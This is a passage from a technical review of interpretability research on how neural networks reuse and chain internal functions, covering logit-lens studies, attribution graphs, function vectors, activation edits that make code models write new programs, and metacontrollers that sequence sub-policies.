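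In between, models often produced an intermediate answer, such as "slow" without the capital. As the blocking moved to later layers, this answer became less common and the complete answer more common, so their curves crossed. The model had apparently extracted one rule from the examples before the other, because a model that learned the combined rule all at once would have gone straight from failure to "Slow".

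Yang and colleagues also tested whether the internal representation of a combined task could help with its parts. They averaged the residual stream over 100 prompts for the combined task and inserted the result into prompts for a single step, with no examples. They measured the benefit as

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the vector} - \text{accuracy without examples}}{\text{accuracy with examples} - \text{accuracy without examples}}.$$

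A strength of 1 means that the vector helped as much as the examples did. The average in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.66, but the two steps of a task often differed greatly. The vector for "antonym, then capitalise" scored 0.92 on antonyms and only 0.24 on capitalisation. The vector for "choose the last item, then give its first letter" scored 0.29 on choosing the item and 1.01 on giving the letter. These results support the idea that the model reuses some task representations, although choosing the best layer for each test inflates the scores somewhat.

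The logit lens showed a similar order when the models processed new inputs. In a task that asked for a country's capital in lower case, the capital's usual spelling peaked in the middle layers, and the lower-case one overtook it a few layers later. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two spellings mean the same thing, and the model might represent the city before selecting either spelling.

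Yang and colleagues found the intermediate result consistently across their tasks, but Khandelwal and Pavlick found it only in some of theirs. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. Both studies found good evidence of two steps when the model had to translate an antonym into Spanish, but the direct route was clearest in a chain of facts about films, which Yang and colleagues did not test. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models solve chains of up to four facts by handling each fact in its own layers, in the order of the problem.

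### From Dallas to Austin

Attribution graphs can show a possible chain in more detail. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method, which starts by building a replacement model where a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLPs' output using features that are easier to interpret. Researchers then graph the features active on a particular prompt and how much each contributes to later features and to the answer.

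*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used an attribution graph, a map of how a model's internal features affect one another and its output, to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

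This is strong evidence of chaining for that prompt, because the edit produced the specific answer expected from a two-step process. It also addresses the main weakness of an attribution graph, which is that the replacement model may work differently from the original. But the graph contained a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin as well. The model can therefore use both the two-step and direct routes on a single question, and a study that assigns each answer to only one route may miss this.

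### A shared workspace for intermediate results

For many tasks to use "Texas", later modules need it in a common format, as the induction heads did. Gurnee, Sofroniew and Lindsey (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argue that language models have such a shared set of representations. The term "global workspace" comes from neuroscience, where it refers to a small part of the brain's activity that many processes can use, while most processing remains automatic.

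Gurnee and colleagues' tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an activation would affect what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. Unlike the logit lens, it includes the typical effect of the layers between the activation and the output. They call the set of representations it identifies the J-space. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, they report that the J-space has all five of the properties they expected of a workspace. The broader claim is that the model can report the contents of this space and use them flexibly in deliberate reasoning.

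Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the J-space as lying in a band of intermediate layers, roughly where Yang and colleagues saw intermediate answers peak. This location is also consistent with a direct route, which could bypass the workspace and leave nothing there to detect.

The method selects representations for their effect on the words the model produces, so the model's ability to report them is expected. The claim that many operations use the same representations matters more for chaining. A good test would be to replace "slow" with "cold" in the J-space and check whether separate prompts for a capital letter, a first letter and a Spanish translation all produce answers based on "cold". Even a positive result would not show that the network selects which operation to apply, because a shared workspace makes an intermediate result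 available without determining which operation will use it.

### When the first result arrives too late

A network can find the right intermediate result too late to use it. Suppose a 32-layer network looks up birth years in layers 10 to 20. If "John Boyne" appears in the residual stream at layer 8, the network can then look up his birth year. If the name first appears at layer 22, the lookup layers have already run. The same model could still answer a direct question about Boyne, because his name would be present from the start.

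Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found that the steps of two-step questions take place in different layers and at different token positions. They proposed backpatching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and reruns the layers in between, so that the second step can use the intermediate result if it didn't the first time.

This may also explain why two invented facts were so hard to combine. A fact stored in early layers can be easy to recall on its own, but to serve as the second step, it must be available after the first step finishes. Familiar facts might be stored at more depths because they appeared in many contexts during pretraining. That would fit with the models succeeding when one fact was familiar, but the experiments did not establish this explanation.

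A network that ran the same layers more than once would have the repair built in. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that GPT-6 Astra has this kind of looped design. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping and that the reports had caused undue alarm. If the reports are right, one forward pass of Astra is not equivalent to one pass through an ordinary stack of layers.

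The extra depth alone may not explain Astra's scores. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. Subramani believes that Astra's opaque serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so the number of steps alone would lead us to expect a smaller improvement. Subramani suggests that looping is especially useful because it lets a model return to facts stored in early layers with a whole vector of information instead of one written token. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, which Subramani finds unconvincing without a specific mechanism. Astra and Sol probably differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show what caused the improvement.

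### Combining skills through examples

Writing down an intermediate result also lets the model use its early layers again, though the model still has to recognise which steps to write. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of reasoning in language models, writing out steps helps most with problems with several logical or symbolic steps and often makes little difference to questions that mainly require knowledge.

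*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could combine two operations, each marked by a symbol whose meaning the model had to learn from the prompt. An asterisk before two words meant replacing each word with its opposite, and a hash sign after them meant swapping their order. The correct answer for "\* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". The prompts contained examples of each operation alone and sometimes of both together.

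More combined examples helped the 12 models with the combined task, but more examples of the single operations usually made them worse at it. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one operation, and did so more often when they saw more examples of it. They seemed to match the question to similar-looking examples, mainly by the symbols. In Mistral-7B, attention patterns for single-operation and combined questions were about as similar to each other as patterns within either group.

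Writing out the intermediate step in the combined examples did not reliably help, because models could still apply an operation at the wrong step. Liu and colleagues got better results by rewriting every single-operation example as a combined one, with a special symbol in place of the missing step. This showed the model where each operation belonged. The improvement suggests that the models could carry out the operations but had trouble identifying their place in the sequence.

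### Harnesses that call a model repeatedly

A harness is a program that runs a language model, gives it tools and decides what text goes into each call. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue that a good harness can turn an unfamiliar task into a series of familiar ones. In a standard design, every new call includes the whole history of the task, so longer tasks produce longer and less familiar prompts. Their preferred design, the Recursive Language Model, stores the material outside the prompt. A main model writes code that divides the material, sends pieces to other language model calls and combines the results.

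Suppose the task is to count the complaints in 10,000 messages. The main model could write a program that splits the messages into groups of 50, calls a model to count the complaints in each group, and adds the results. With 80,000 messages, the program would make eight times as many calls, but each would still contain 50 messages. Zhang and colleagues describe such calls as "locally in-distribution", meaning that the model can handle each one reliably even if the full task is new.

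A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was trained on short tasks, using reinforcement learning with several harnesses, and tested on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the recursive harness, performance on long tasks rose roughly in line with performance on short ones. The model without a harness often learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones. A simpler harness that could run code but not make further model calls also did well when a program could solve the whole task, but did poorly when the model had to read and judge many pieces of text.

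The recursive harness also helped the model transfer a strategy between subjects. For instance, training it to find texts with a similar writing style improved its ability to find similar mathematics problems. On tasks where Zhang and colleagues could check individual calls, the calls were about as accurate in the test as in training. This supports their explanation that the model was reusing a reliable operation within a larger procedure.

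Chaining is much easier to verify in the harness than inside a network, because the code and most intermediate results are readable. Selection is also visible, because the main model writes the program that determines which calls to make. But the reusable part is an entire call to a language model, and ordinary code stores its result and passes it on. A network's success with the harness therefore doesn't show that it can select and chain its own internal modules.

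## Installing and combining functions by editing activations

An experimenter can test for reuse inside the network by copying the internal representation of a function from one prompt into an unrelated one and checking whether the model carries out the function. For example, if a vector from a prompt listing several pairs of opposites makes the model answer "slow" when given only the word "fast", the vector must specify the antonym task in a form the rest of the network can use. This is a harder test than counting shared components or disabling them.

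### Task vectors and function vectors

A language model given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" should answer "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether the model first condenses the examples into a representation of the task and then applies it to the query. They ran models on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the models on "Corn →" alone and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one, which they call a task vector. The task vector could not contain the answer for corn, because the prompt it came from did not mention corn.

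Across 18 tasks, the models kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt, compared with 10 to 20% with neither the examples nor the vector. The vector could also override examples. When the prompt showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model gave the capital 77% of the time. All the answers were single tokens, and Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the network forms or uses the vector. A later study, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples.

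Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. They recorded each head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts, to see how much that head helped the model recover the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they chose the ten heads with the largest effect across all tasks. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs,

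$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on that task.

Adding the vector about a third of the way through GPT-J raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, with no examples in the prompt. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the word's antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

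Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector works just by making likely answers more probable, for instance by raising the score of every capital city. They built a vector that favoured the same 100 words as the antonym vector, but it scored only 4.8%, against 48.2% for the original. Function vectors also had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation that later layers carry out.

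Todd and colleagues then tried to assemble a new function by arithmetic. Given a list of countries, one task was to copy the first, another was to copy the last, and a third was to name the capital of the first. They combined the three vectors to get the capital of the last:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}.$$

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on several tasks of this kind.

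| Operation on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector from the task itself | Vector from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capital cities, the sum worked better than ten examples, but it almost failed for antonyms and French. Todd and colleagues suggest that the successes may depend on the two vectors using complementary mechanisms, with one picking a word from the list and the other transforming it. Later work has combined vectors in other ways. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) blends vectors for spatial relations to represent relations that have no vector of their own, and *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* applies several instructions at once.

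Function vectors are less general than their success in new sentences suggests. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that vectors for the same concept pointed in nearly unrelated (orthogonal) directions when they came from different question formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice. It also found concept vectors that were more stable across formats, but they differed from the ones that drove the models' answers.

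### The factored world hypothesis

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect separate representations that are added together. Suppose the next word in a text depends on two hidden conditions, each with three possible states. A network could track the probability of all nine pairs, which takes eight numbers because the probabilities must sum to 1. It could instead track each condition separately, which takes two numbers per condition, or four in total. With five such conditions, the joint version needs 242 dimensions and the separate version needs 10. The separate version loses information only if the conditions remain correlated once the text is known.

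The factored world hypothesis is that transformers tend to represent each condition in its own set of directions, orthogonal to the others, even when this makes their predictions somewhat worse. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes, merging the five outputs into a single token at each step. Nothing in the tokens revealed that there were five processes, yet the networks' activations occupied about 10 dimensions, rather than the 242 needed to represent the processes jointly. Larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results. When the processes depended on one another, the networks still learned separate representations first and added dimensions later.

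In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to sources that share a part. For example, programs in Java and Rust may both add up the digits of a number, and a network could represent digit sums once for each language or once for all of them. If the shared part needs 10 dimensions and each of 20 sources needs 5 of its own, separate copies take $20 \times 15 = 300$ dimensions, while a single copy takes $10 + 20 \times 5 = 110$. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) had already found some evidence of sharing between programming languages. Vectors from Python code could correct a model's mistakes about data types in TypeScript, and vice versa.

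### Turning a digit sum into a digit product

In the experiments by Christensen and colleagues, each prompt describes a program and ends with a formatting instruction, the suffix, which is the same in every prompt. As a transformer reads, its attention layers store two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which later positions use to find and copy information. Once the model has read the prompt, the experimenters can block attention to the description. The model then has to write the program from what it stored at the suffix, and this stored state, $Z$, is what they edit. They predict that it is approximately a sum,

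$$Z \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(\lambda) + Z_S(s),$$

where $f$ is the function, $\lambda$ is the programming language and $s$ is the strategy, which is either iteration (repeating a step in a loop) or recursion (a function that calls itself). $Z_0$ is common to all tasks.

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python program that adds up the digits of a number, which turns 347 into 14. The experimenter wants the model to write one that multiplies them, which would give 84. They collect the states for both functions in other languages, such as Java and Rust, and average the differences:

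$$\Delta = \operatorname*{mean}_{\lambda' \neq \text{Python}} \big[\bar{Z}(\text{product}, \lambda') - \bar{Z}(\text{sum}, \lambda')\big] \approx Z_F(\text{product}) - Z_F(\text{sum}).$$

Here $\bar{Z}$ is the average state over prompts for a given function and language. Within each difference, both states come from the same language, so the language term cancels. Adding $\Delta$ to the Python state should therefore replace only the function:

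$$Z_0 + Z_F(\text{sum}) + Z_L(\text{Python}) + \Delta \approx Z_0 + Z_F(\text{product}) + Z_L(\text{Python}).$$

No Python prompt contributed to the edit, so if the model now writes a correct Python program for digit products, the difference between the two functions must have a similar form in several languages. Christensen and colleagues use this case to explain their prediction, but their main tests don't edit Python prompts, because the models write Python by default and including it would inflate the scores.

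The same method gives three tests:

| Test | Original prompt | Edits | Intended program |
|---|---|---|---|
| transport | digit sum in Java | sum to product | digit product in Java |
| installation | Java, with no function | no function to product | digit product in Java |
| composition | no function or language | no function to product, and no language to Haskell | digit product in Haskell |

In the composition test, the function edit comes from prompts in languages other than Haskell, and the language edit comes from prompts for other functions. The model therefore has to combine a function and a language that never occurred together in the prompts used to make the edits.

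### What the edited models wrote

Christensen and colleagues first looked for models that store enough information at the suffix. They gave 26 instruction-tuned models 31 programming tasks in each of ten languages, then repeated all 310 problems with the description blocked. The most capable coding models still solved a substantial share. They used the top three, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B, for the main tests. They added RWKV-7, a 13-billion-parameter recurrent network, because it carries all its information forward in a running state that they could edit. Their control was Pythia-6.9b, which had little training on code.

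The main tests used four functions that the chosen models could write with the description blocked: the sum of a number's digits, their product, the sum of their squares, and the number of even digits. Each test of function or language had 36 trials, and each test that involved strategy had 72. A program had to pass six checks of its output to count as a success.

Function and language edits taken from other contexts generally had most of the effect of edits taken from the recipient's own context. Success remained high when the experimenters combined function and language, but adding strategy as a third factor made the task substantially harder. The edits had no comparable effect in Pythia, so they do not produce working code in every model. However, Pythia is a weak control for reusability, because a model that codes poorly could fail even if it had a reusable representation.

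Strategy may be harder to combine because it depends partly on the programming language. After an iteration edit from Haskell, Gemma wrote valid Java that processed the digits as a stream, although it normally used a loop when asked for iteration in Java. The strategy edit therefore carried some information about Haskell, and the additive model doesn't account for this.

Christensen and colleagues also tested edits that modify a function. For instance, they estimated the change in state from a digit sum to its square and added it to the state for a digit product. Given 347, the model should then return the square of the digit product, $84^2 = 7{,}056$. They estimated the edits only from functions, languages and wordings other than those being tested.

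| Model | Successes in 160 trials |
|---|---|
| RWKV-7 | 111 (69%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 (55%) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 (44%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48 (30%) |

Random edits and edits for the wrong modification never succeeded. In 48 of RWKV's 49 failures, the program contained a recognisable but faulty version of the modification. The representation of "square the result" therefore transfers to new functions, but much less reliably in some models than in others.

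Prompt wording also matters. In the main tests, the prompts used to make an edit and the prompt that received it described the task in identical words, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge probably raised the scores. When the wording differed, the edits still largely worked, but their success rate fell noticeably, especially for edits made from prompts in the recipient's own language. Averaging over several languages may help by removing details of the wording. Christensen and colleagues also cite *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), which found that instructions and examples rely on largely distinct but partly overlapping mechanisms.

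Averaging can also remove part of the function. Christensen and colleagues invented a function, kanex, that adds 1 to each digit before summing, so 347 gives 17. They showed Gemma-4-31B a program for kanex, blocked attention to it, and copied the stored state into a prompt that contained no program but asked for one in another language. With the state from a single program, Gemma wrote kanex correctly in 42 of 50 trials. With a state averaged over programs in several languages, it wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten target languages. Averaged states for two more familiar functions worked almost perfectly, so the extra step in kanex was apparently represented less consistently.

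The stored state did not seem to be a copy of the program. When an example in the requested language was visible, Gemma-4-31B reproduced it exactly in 39 of 40 trials. With the example blocked, it never produced an exact copy, but 31 of its 40 programs were still correct. RWKV, however, reproduced 35 of 40 examples exactly from a transferred state, so its success may depend more on copying than Gemma's does. The capable models could also transfer functions learned through training. After fine-tuning on nine Python examples of an invented function, they could write it in some other languages, whereas Pythia could write it only in Python.

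### Two networks with the same loss

To study how such states arise, Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial version of programming, with three functions and eight languages. Each function produces a different pattern of symbols. For example, one produces two random digits from 0 to 2, followed by a third that is usually their sum modulo 3. Each language represents the symbols with tokens common to all languages 80% of the time and with its own tokens otherwise. Stretches of symbols are separated by blank tokens, which carry no information about the function or the language.

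One kind of transformer could attend, in each layer, only to the current token and the seven before it, while the other could attend to the whole sequence. Averaged over three training runs, both kinds had a next-token prediction loss within 0.001 nats (the unit of prediction error) of the theoretical minimum.

For the composition test, each network read 36 tokens that contained no information about the function or the language, followed by four blanks. The experimenters blocked attention to the 36 tokens and added a function edit and a language edit to the keys and values at the blanks. A test succeeded if the network's predictions matched the intended function and language. The success rate was 0.99 with the narrow window and 0.09 with full attention. An ideal predictor with no information about either factor would score about 0.03.

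The network with full attention had a success rate of only 0.08 once attention to the description was blocked, even when the prompt specified the right function and language, so the edits were not its main problem. It had stored very little at the blanks, probably because it could attend to the description directly. A network with a narrow window can't attend to the description after a few tokens, so it has to carry the information forward. In that network, the edits still worked after 16 blanks, when the description was well outside the window.

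A network can therefore predict well without having a reusable state at a given place. The other network, which scored 0.09, could still keep a reusable state at the description tokens. Depth may also have contributed to the difference, because the network with the narrow window had eight layers and the other had four.

The coding models fit this explanation to some extent. The best performers in the screen either combine full attention with a more limited kind or are fully recurrent, which could lead them to carry information forward. But they also tend to be newer and better at coding, so the screen cannot show which difference matters. In Mistral-Small-3.2, edits at the suffix largely failed. They did not override the description when the model had access to it, and when the model had no access, its coding became much worse.

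### Edits and the model's usual computation

An edit may also work through a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen when an experimenter copies only part of a state. Suppose one direction in activation space changes with the prompt but has no effect on later layers, while a second would affect the output but normally stays at zero. Two prompts might then have states with coordinates $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. Copying the whole second state into the first run leaves the second coordinate at zero, so the output doesn't change. But copying only the part along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate now changes the output, although it was zero for both prompts.

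Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report in *Whose Effect Is It?* that researchers disagree about whether this explains a particular published result. The paper's more general check compares the effect of copying part of a state with the effect of copying all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a learned direction for sentiment that scored 109.8%, where copying the whole state scores 100%. They prove that the effects of orthogonal parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained edits to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding a larger one.

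Christensen and colleagues calculate their edits from averages rather than training them to have a large effect, so this kind of inflation is less of a concern. Blocking the description is a more serious concern, because the models normally use it. Gemma-4-31B needed a longer suffix to store more instructions, and it also tended to reread the ones that mattered less to the computation. In ordinary use, the model seems to rely on both the stored state and the description, at least for complex programs.

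The main tests also used models that were unusually good at storing information at the suffix, and short calculations that those models could already write from it. These tests are strong evidence that some models have reusable representations, but they do not show how common such representations are or whether they extend to large programs.

The experiments provide some evidence about how the model selects a function. As the experimenters gradually moved the stored state from one function to another, the model switched abruptly between the two and wrote fewer valid programs near the boundary, so the stored state helps determine which function the model writes. But the experimenters chose the function, and in normal use the prompt names it.

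The evidence does not show chaining, because a program has its function, language and strategy all at once, and none of them produces an input for another. Even with "multiply the digits, then square the result", the finished program carries out the steps, so the network need not compute either one itself. Adding edits for separate operations also cannot specify their order, because the edits have the same sum either way. Order can change the result. For 347, squaring each digit and then adding gives 74, while adding the digits and then squaring gives 196. To make one operation follow another, an experimenter can apply the edits at different times, as Kobayashi and colleagues did with their controllers.

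## Controllers that chain sub-policies over time

Kobayashi and colleagues at Google applied edits one after another in networks that had learned to imitate agents with goals. Each edit made the network pursue one goal for many time steps. The experiment therefore tests the kind of chaining used with options, where one stretch of behaviour ends and another begins. It is the most direct test of whether a single network's sub-policies can run in new orders.

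### A course of coloured squares

In one environment, an agent moves on a seven-by-seven grid with four walls and eight coloured squares in random places. A task is a list of colours to visit in order, and the agent fails if it steps on the wrong colour. The colours come in four fixed pairs, and each pair is one subgoal. In the other environment, the agent is a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, which has to walk to colours on a smaller grid. Each colour is a subgoal, and the ant's action at each time step is eight numbers that control the turning force at its joints.

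The test tasks are longer than the training tasks, and their subgoals come in new orders. The grid has four subgoals, A, B, C and D. The network trained on tasks with three subgoals, such as ACB and DBA, and the test task was ABCDAB. Of the 12 possible transitions from one subgoal to a different one, the training tasks contain eight, and the test task contains only the other four (AB, BC, CD and DA). The ant's test task also contains only transitions that were missing from its training tasks. A network that had only learned which subgoal usually follows which would go wrong at the first transition.

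The networks learned from recordings of what expert agents observed and did on the training tasks, without rewards or subgoal labels. A transformer learned to predict the next action and observation in the grid, and a recurrent network did the same for the ant. Language model pretraining is similar in that the text doesn't come with labels for what its writers were trying to achieve.

### From reading a goal to setting one

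Kobayashi and colleagues first trained linear probes to identify the current subgoal from the transformer's residual stream. Accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the layers, compared with about 25% for guessing among four subgoals. The probes' confidence increased as an agent got closer to its subgoal. Some early errors are unavoidable because the first steps towards the red subgoal can be the same as the first steps towards the green one.

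To test whether the network uses this information, they also tried to set the subgoal themselves. For each subgoal, they trained a controller, a matrix $U$ that changes the residual stream $e$ at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue.$$

They kept the network's weights fixed and trained each $U$ on labelled recordings, so that the network would predict the actions of an agent with that subgoal. A function vector adds the same numbers every time, but $Ue$ depends on the current state, so one controller can have different effects in different states.

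When the researchers switched the controllers on by hand in the right order, the networks completed the test tasks at a high rate, with no further training. The skill probably came from the network rather than the controllers. In the grid, each controller had only 8,192 trainable parameters and stayed the same in every layout, so the network had to find the way round the walls. Controllers also generalised better when the network had trained for longer beforehand, which suggests the same thing.

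The controllers worked best in the middle layers, although probes could read the subgoal in every layer from the middle to the last. An edit near the output leaves the network few layers in which to turn the subgoal into an action.

This is good evidence of reuse and of chaining in new orders. However, one sub-policy passes the agent's position to the next, not an internal vector such as the one for "slow". The first controller leaves the agent on a coloured square, and the second starts from there. The experiment shows that long behaviours can follow one another, but it doesn't test whether a network can pass one function's output to another within a forward pass.

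### A second network that finds the switches

Next, Kobayashi and colleagues removed the labels and the manual switching. They attached a metacontroller, a second network that reads the residual stream, generates controllers and decides when to change them. At each time step:

1. An encoder proposes a code $\tilde z_t$, a list of eight numbers.
2. A switch produces a value $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the proposal to accept.
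3. A decoder turns the resulting code $z_t$ into a controller $U_t$.

The rule for updating the code is

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}.$$

If $\beta_t$ is 0, the old code stays and the same controller continues. If it is 1, the new proposal replaces the old code. A value in between would blend the two, so a metacontroller could learn to shift gradually from one controller to another without a clear switch.

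During this training, the encoder has access to the whole recording, including the future, because the subgoal is often unclear until the agent gets closer to it. The switch uses only the past and present, so it can also work on new tasks. The training minimises

$$L(\phi) = \sum_t \Big[-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big],$$

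added up over the recordings, where $\phi$ stands for the metacontroller's weights. The first term is small when the controlled network predicts the expert's actions $a_t$ from the observations $o$ and codes $z$. The second limits how much information the codes carry. The encoder draws each proposal from a bell curve with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$, and the term measures how far this curve is from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the limit. Without it, an encoder with access to the future could put the next action into the code at every step, and the codes would not need to represent subgoals at all.

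For a single number with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the penalty before multiplying by $\alpha$ is $\tfrac12(m^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2)$. A proposal from the standard normal curve has zero penalty and carries no information. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 is much more precise and has a penalty of about 3.8. When the switch is at 0, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can return to the standard normal curve without penalty. The encoder can therefore keep the total penalty low by proposing a precise code once, at the start of a subgoal, and then keeping it.

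The metacontroller learned to keep its switch close to 0 or 1, and the times it switched matched the true changes of subgoal almost perfectly in both environments, although training included no penalty for switching often. It discovered sub-policies better when the recorded experts behaved almost optimally, whereas the original network formed usable representations even from noisy experts.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested what the codes mean by running the ant with random codes, keeping those that were active when it reached a given colour, and reusing them in new layouts. Switching on such a code at time step 30 raised the rate of reaching the intended colour from 23% to 36%. For a change of subgoal that never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The codes keep some of their meaning in new settings, but most attempts failed. The selection of codes was crude, since the ant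 may have reached a colour by chance under a code that meant something else.

### Why the original network stays frozen

The metacontroller found the subgoals only when the original network's weights stayed fixed. Kobayashi and colleagues compared this with training both networks together on the same objective, for many values of $\alpha$. With joint training, most values led to a single switch at the start of the recording. The objective still reached a low value, but the codes did not divide the behaviour into subgoals.

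One plausible reason is that a network whose weights can change can learn to unpack a single code into the whole course of behaviour, so it doesn't need a new code at each subgoal. A frozen network already represents behaviour in its own way, and the metacontroller has to work with that representation. In the frozen case, once the switches lined up with the subgoals, a small increase in the information in the codes led to a large drop in prediction error. Many values of $\alpha$ therefore favoured switching at the subgoals.

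This is some of the experiment's best evidence that pretraining produced the sub-policies, because the same metacontroller with the same objective did not find them in joint training. In the grid, joint training started from random weights, so the lack of pretraining could explain the failure. But in the ant environment, joint training started from the pretrained network and still lost the subgoals. The analysis used only one pretrained network per environment, chosen at random, with ten training runs for each value of $\alpha$.

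### Reinforcement learning on internal codes

Reinforcement learning on language models typically gives a reward only at the end, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. Kobayashi and colleagues likewise rewarded the agent only when it had completed the whole test task. When the pretrained network sampled one action at a time, it succeeded roughly once in a million attempts. It reproduced sequences from its training data but hardly ever tried new combinations of subgoals.

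In internal reinforcement learning, a new policy chooses codes instead of actions. It replaces the encoder, which needed information about the future. After the policy chooses a code, the frozen network acts under the corresponding controller until the switch passes a threshold, and then the policy chooses again. If each code stood for exactly one of the four subgoals, six randomly chosen codes would give the right order for the grid task once in 4,096 attempts on average.

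| Method | Result on the test tasks |
|---|---|
| internal reinforcement learning | high success rate |
| reinforcement learning on single actions | too few successes to learn from |
| internal reinforcement learning with a new code at every time step | many early successes, but little improvement |
| internal reinforcement learning after joint training of both networks | close to zero |
| CompILE, an earlier method that finds subgoals in recordings | close to zero |

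None of the alternatives learned the tasks within a million episodes. The third row is the most informative because this version had the same frozen network and started with a high success rate. Exploring with internal codes was not enough, because the policy also had to make few enough decisions to learn which ones led to the reward.

Kobayashi and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which the policy picks one code $z$ at the start and receives a reward $r$ at the end. Training can work out how the code affected every later action, or it can treat the frozen network as part of the environment and consider only the code. The two learning signals are

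$$r\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_z \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r\,\epsilon,$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)$ is the probability of the action taken at step $t$, given the history $s_t$ and the code, and $\epsilon$ is the random amount by which the chosen code differed from the policy's average choice. The first signal adds up noise from all $T$ actions. The second contains one random choice, however long the behaviour lasts. The first can still be better for short tasks, since it uses more information about how the code works.

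The comparison covers 30 runs per method, but both environments have a hierarchy that suits internal reinforcement learning. For each method, the researchers also chose settings such as $\alpha$ by their reward on the test task, so the procedure used some feedback from the test, even though it never used subgoal labels. They say the large advantage should be interpreted with care because the setting was so controlled.

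### Native and added selection

The pretrained network, which was not a language model, supplied the reusable parts, but the metacontroller selected them. The experiment is much stronger evidence for reuse and chaining than for selection. Selection is *native selection* when weights that a network acquired in its own training choose the next sub-policy, and *added selection* when something else does, such as a person, a search program or a second network.

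In the finished system, the two networks together form a larger network that selects its own sub-policies, so the boundary between them is arguably arbitrary. But engineers built this larger network with a separate switch and a separate code, so its structure does not show that ordinary training would produce anything similar.

The original network may also have had its own mechanism for choosing the next subgoal, since it had to finish one subgoal and begin another when it imitated an expert without a controller. The metacontroller's switch detected the end of a subgoal from the residual stream, so that information was already available inside the original network. But it failed to explore new orders of subgoals, which suggests that any such mechanism followed familiar ones. An experimenter could look for this mechanism by triggering the end-of-subgoal signal early, with no controller attached.

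### Sub-policies cut out of trained networks

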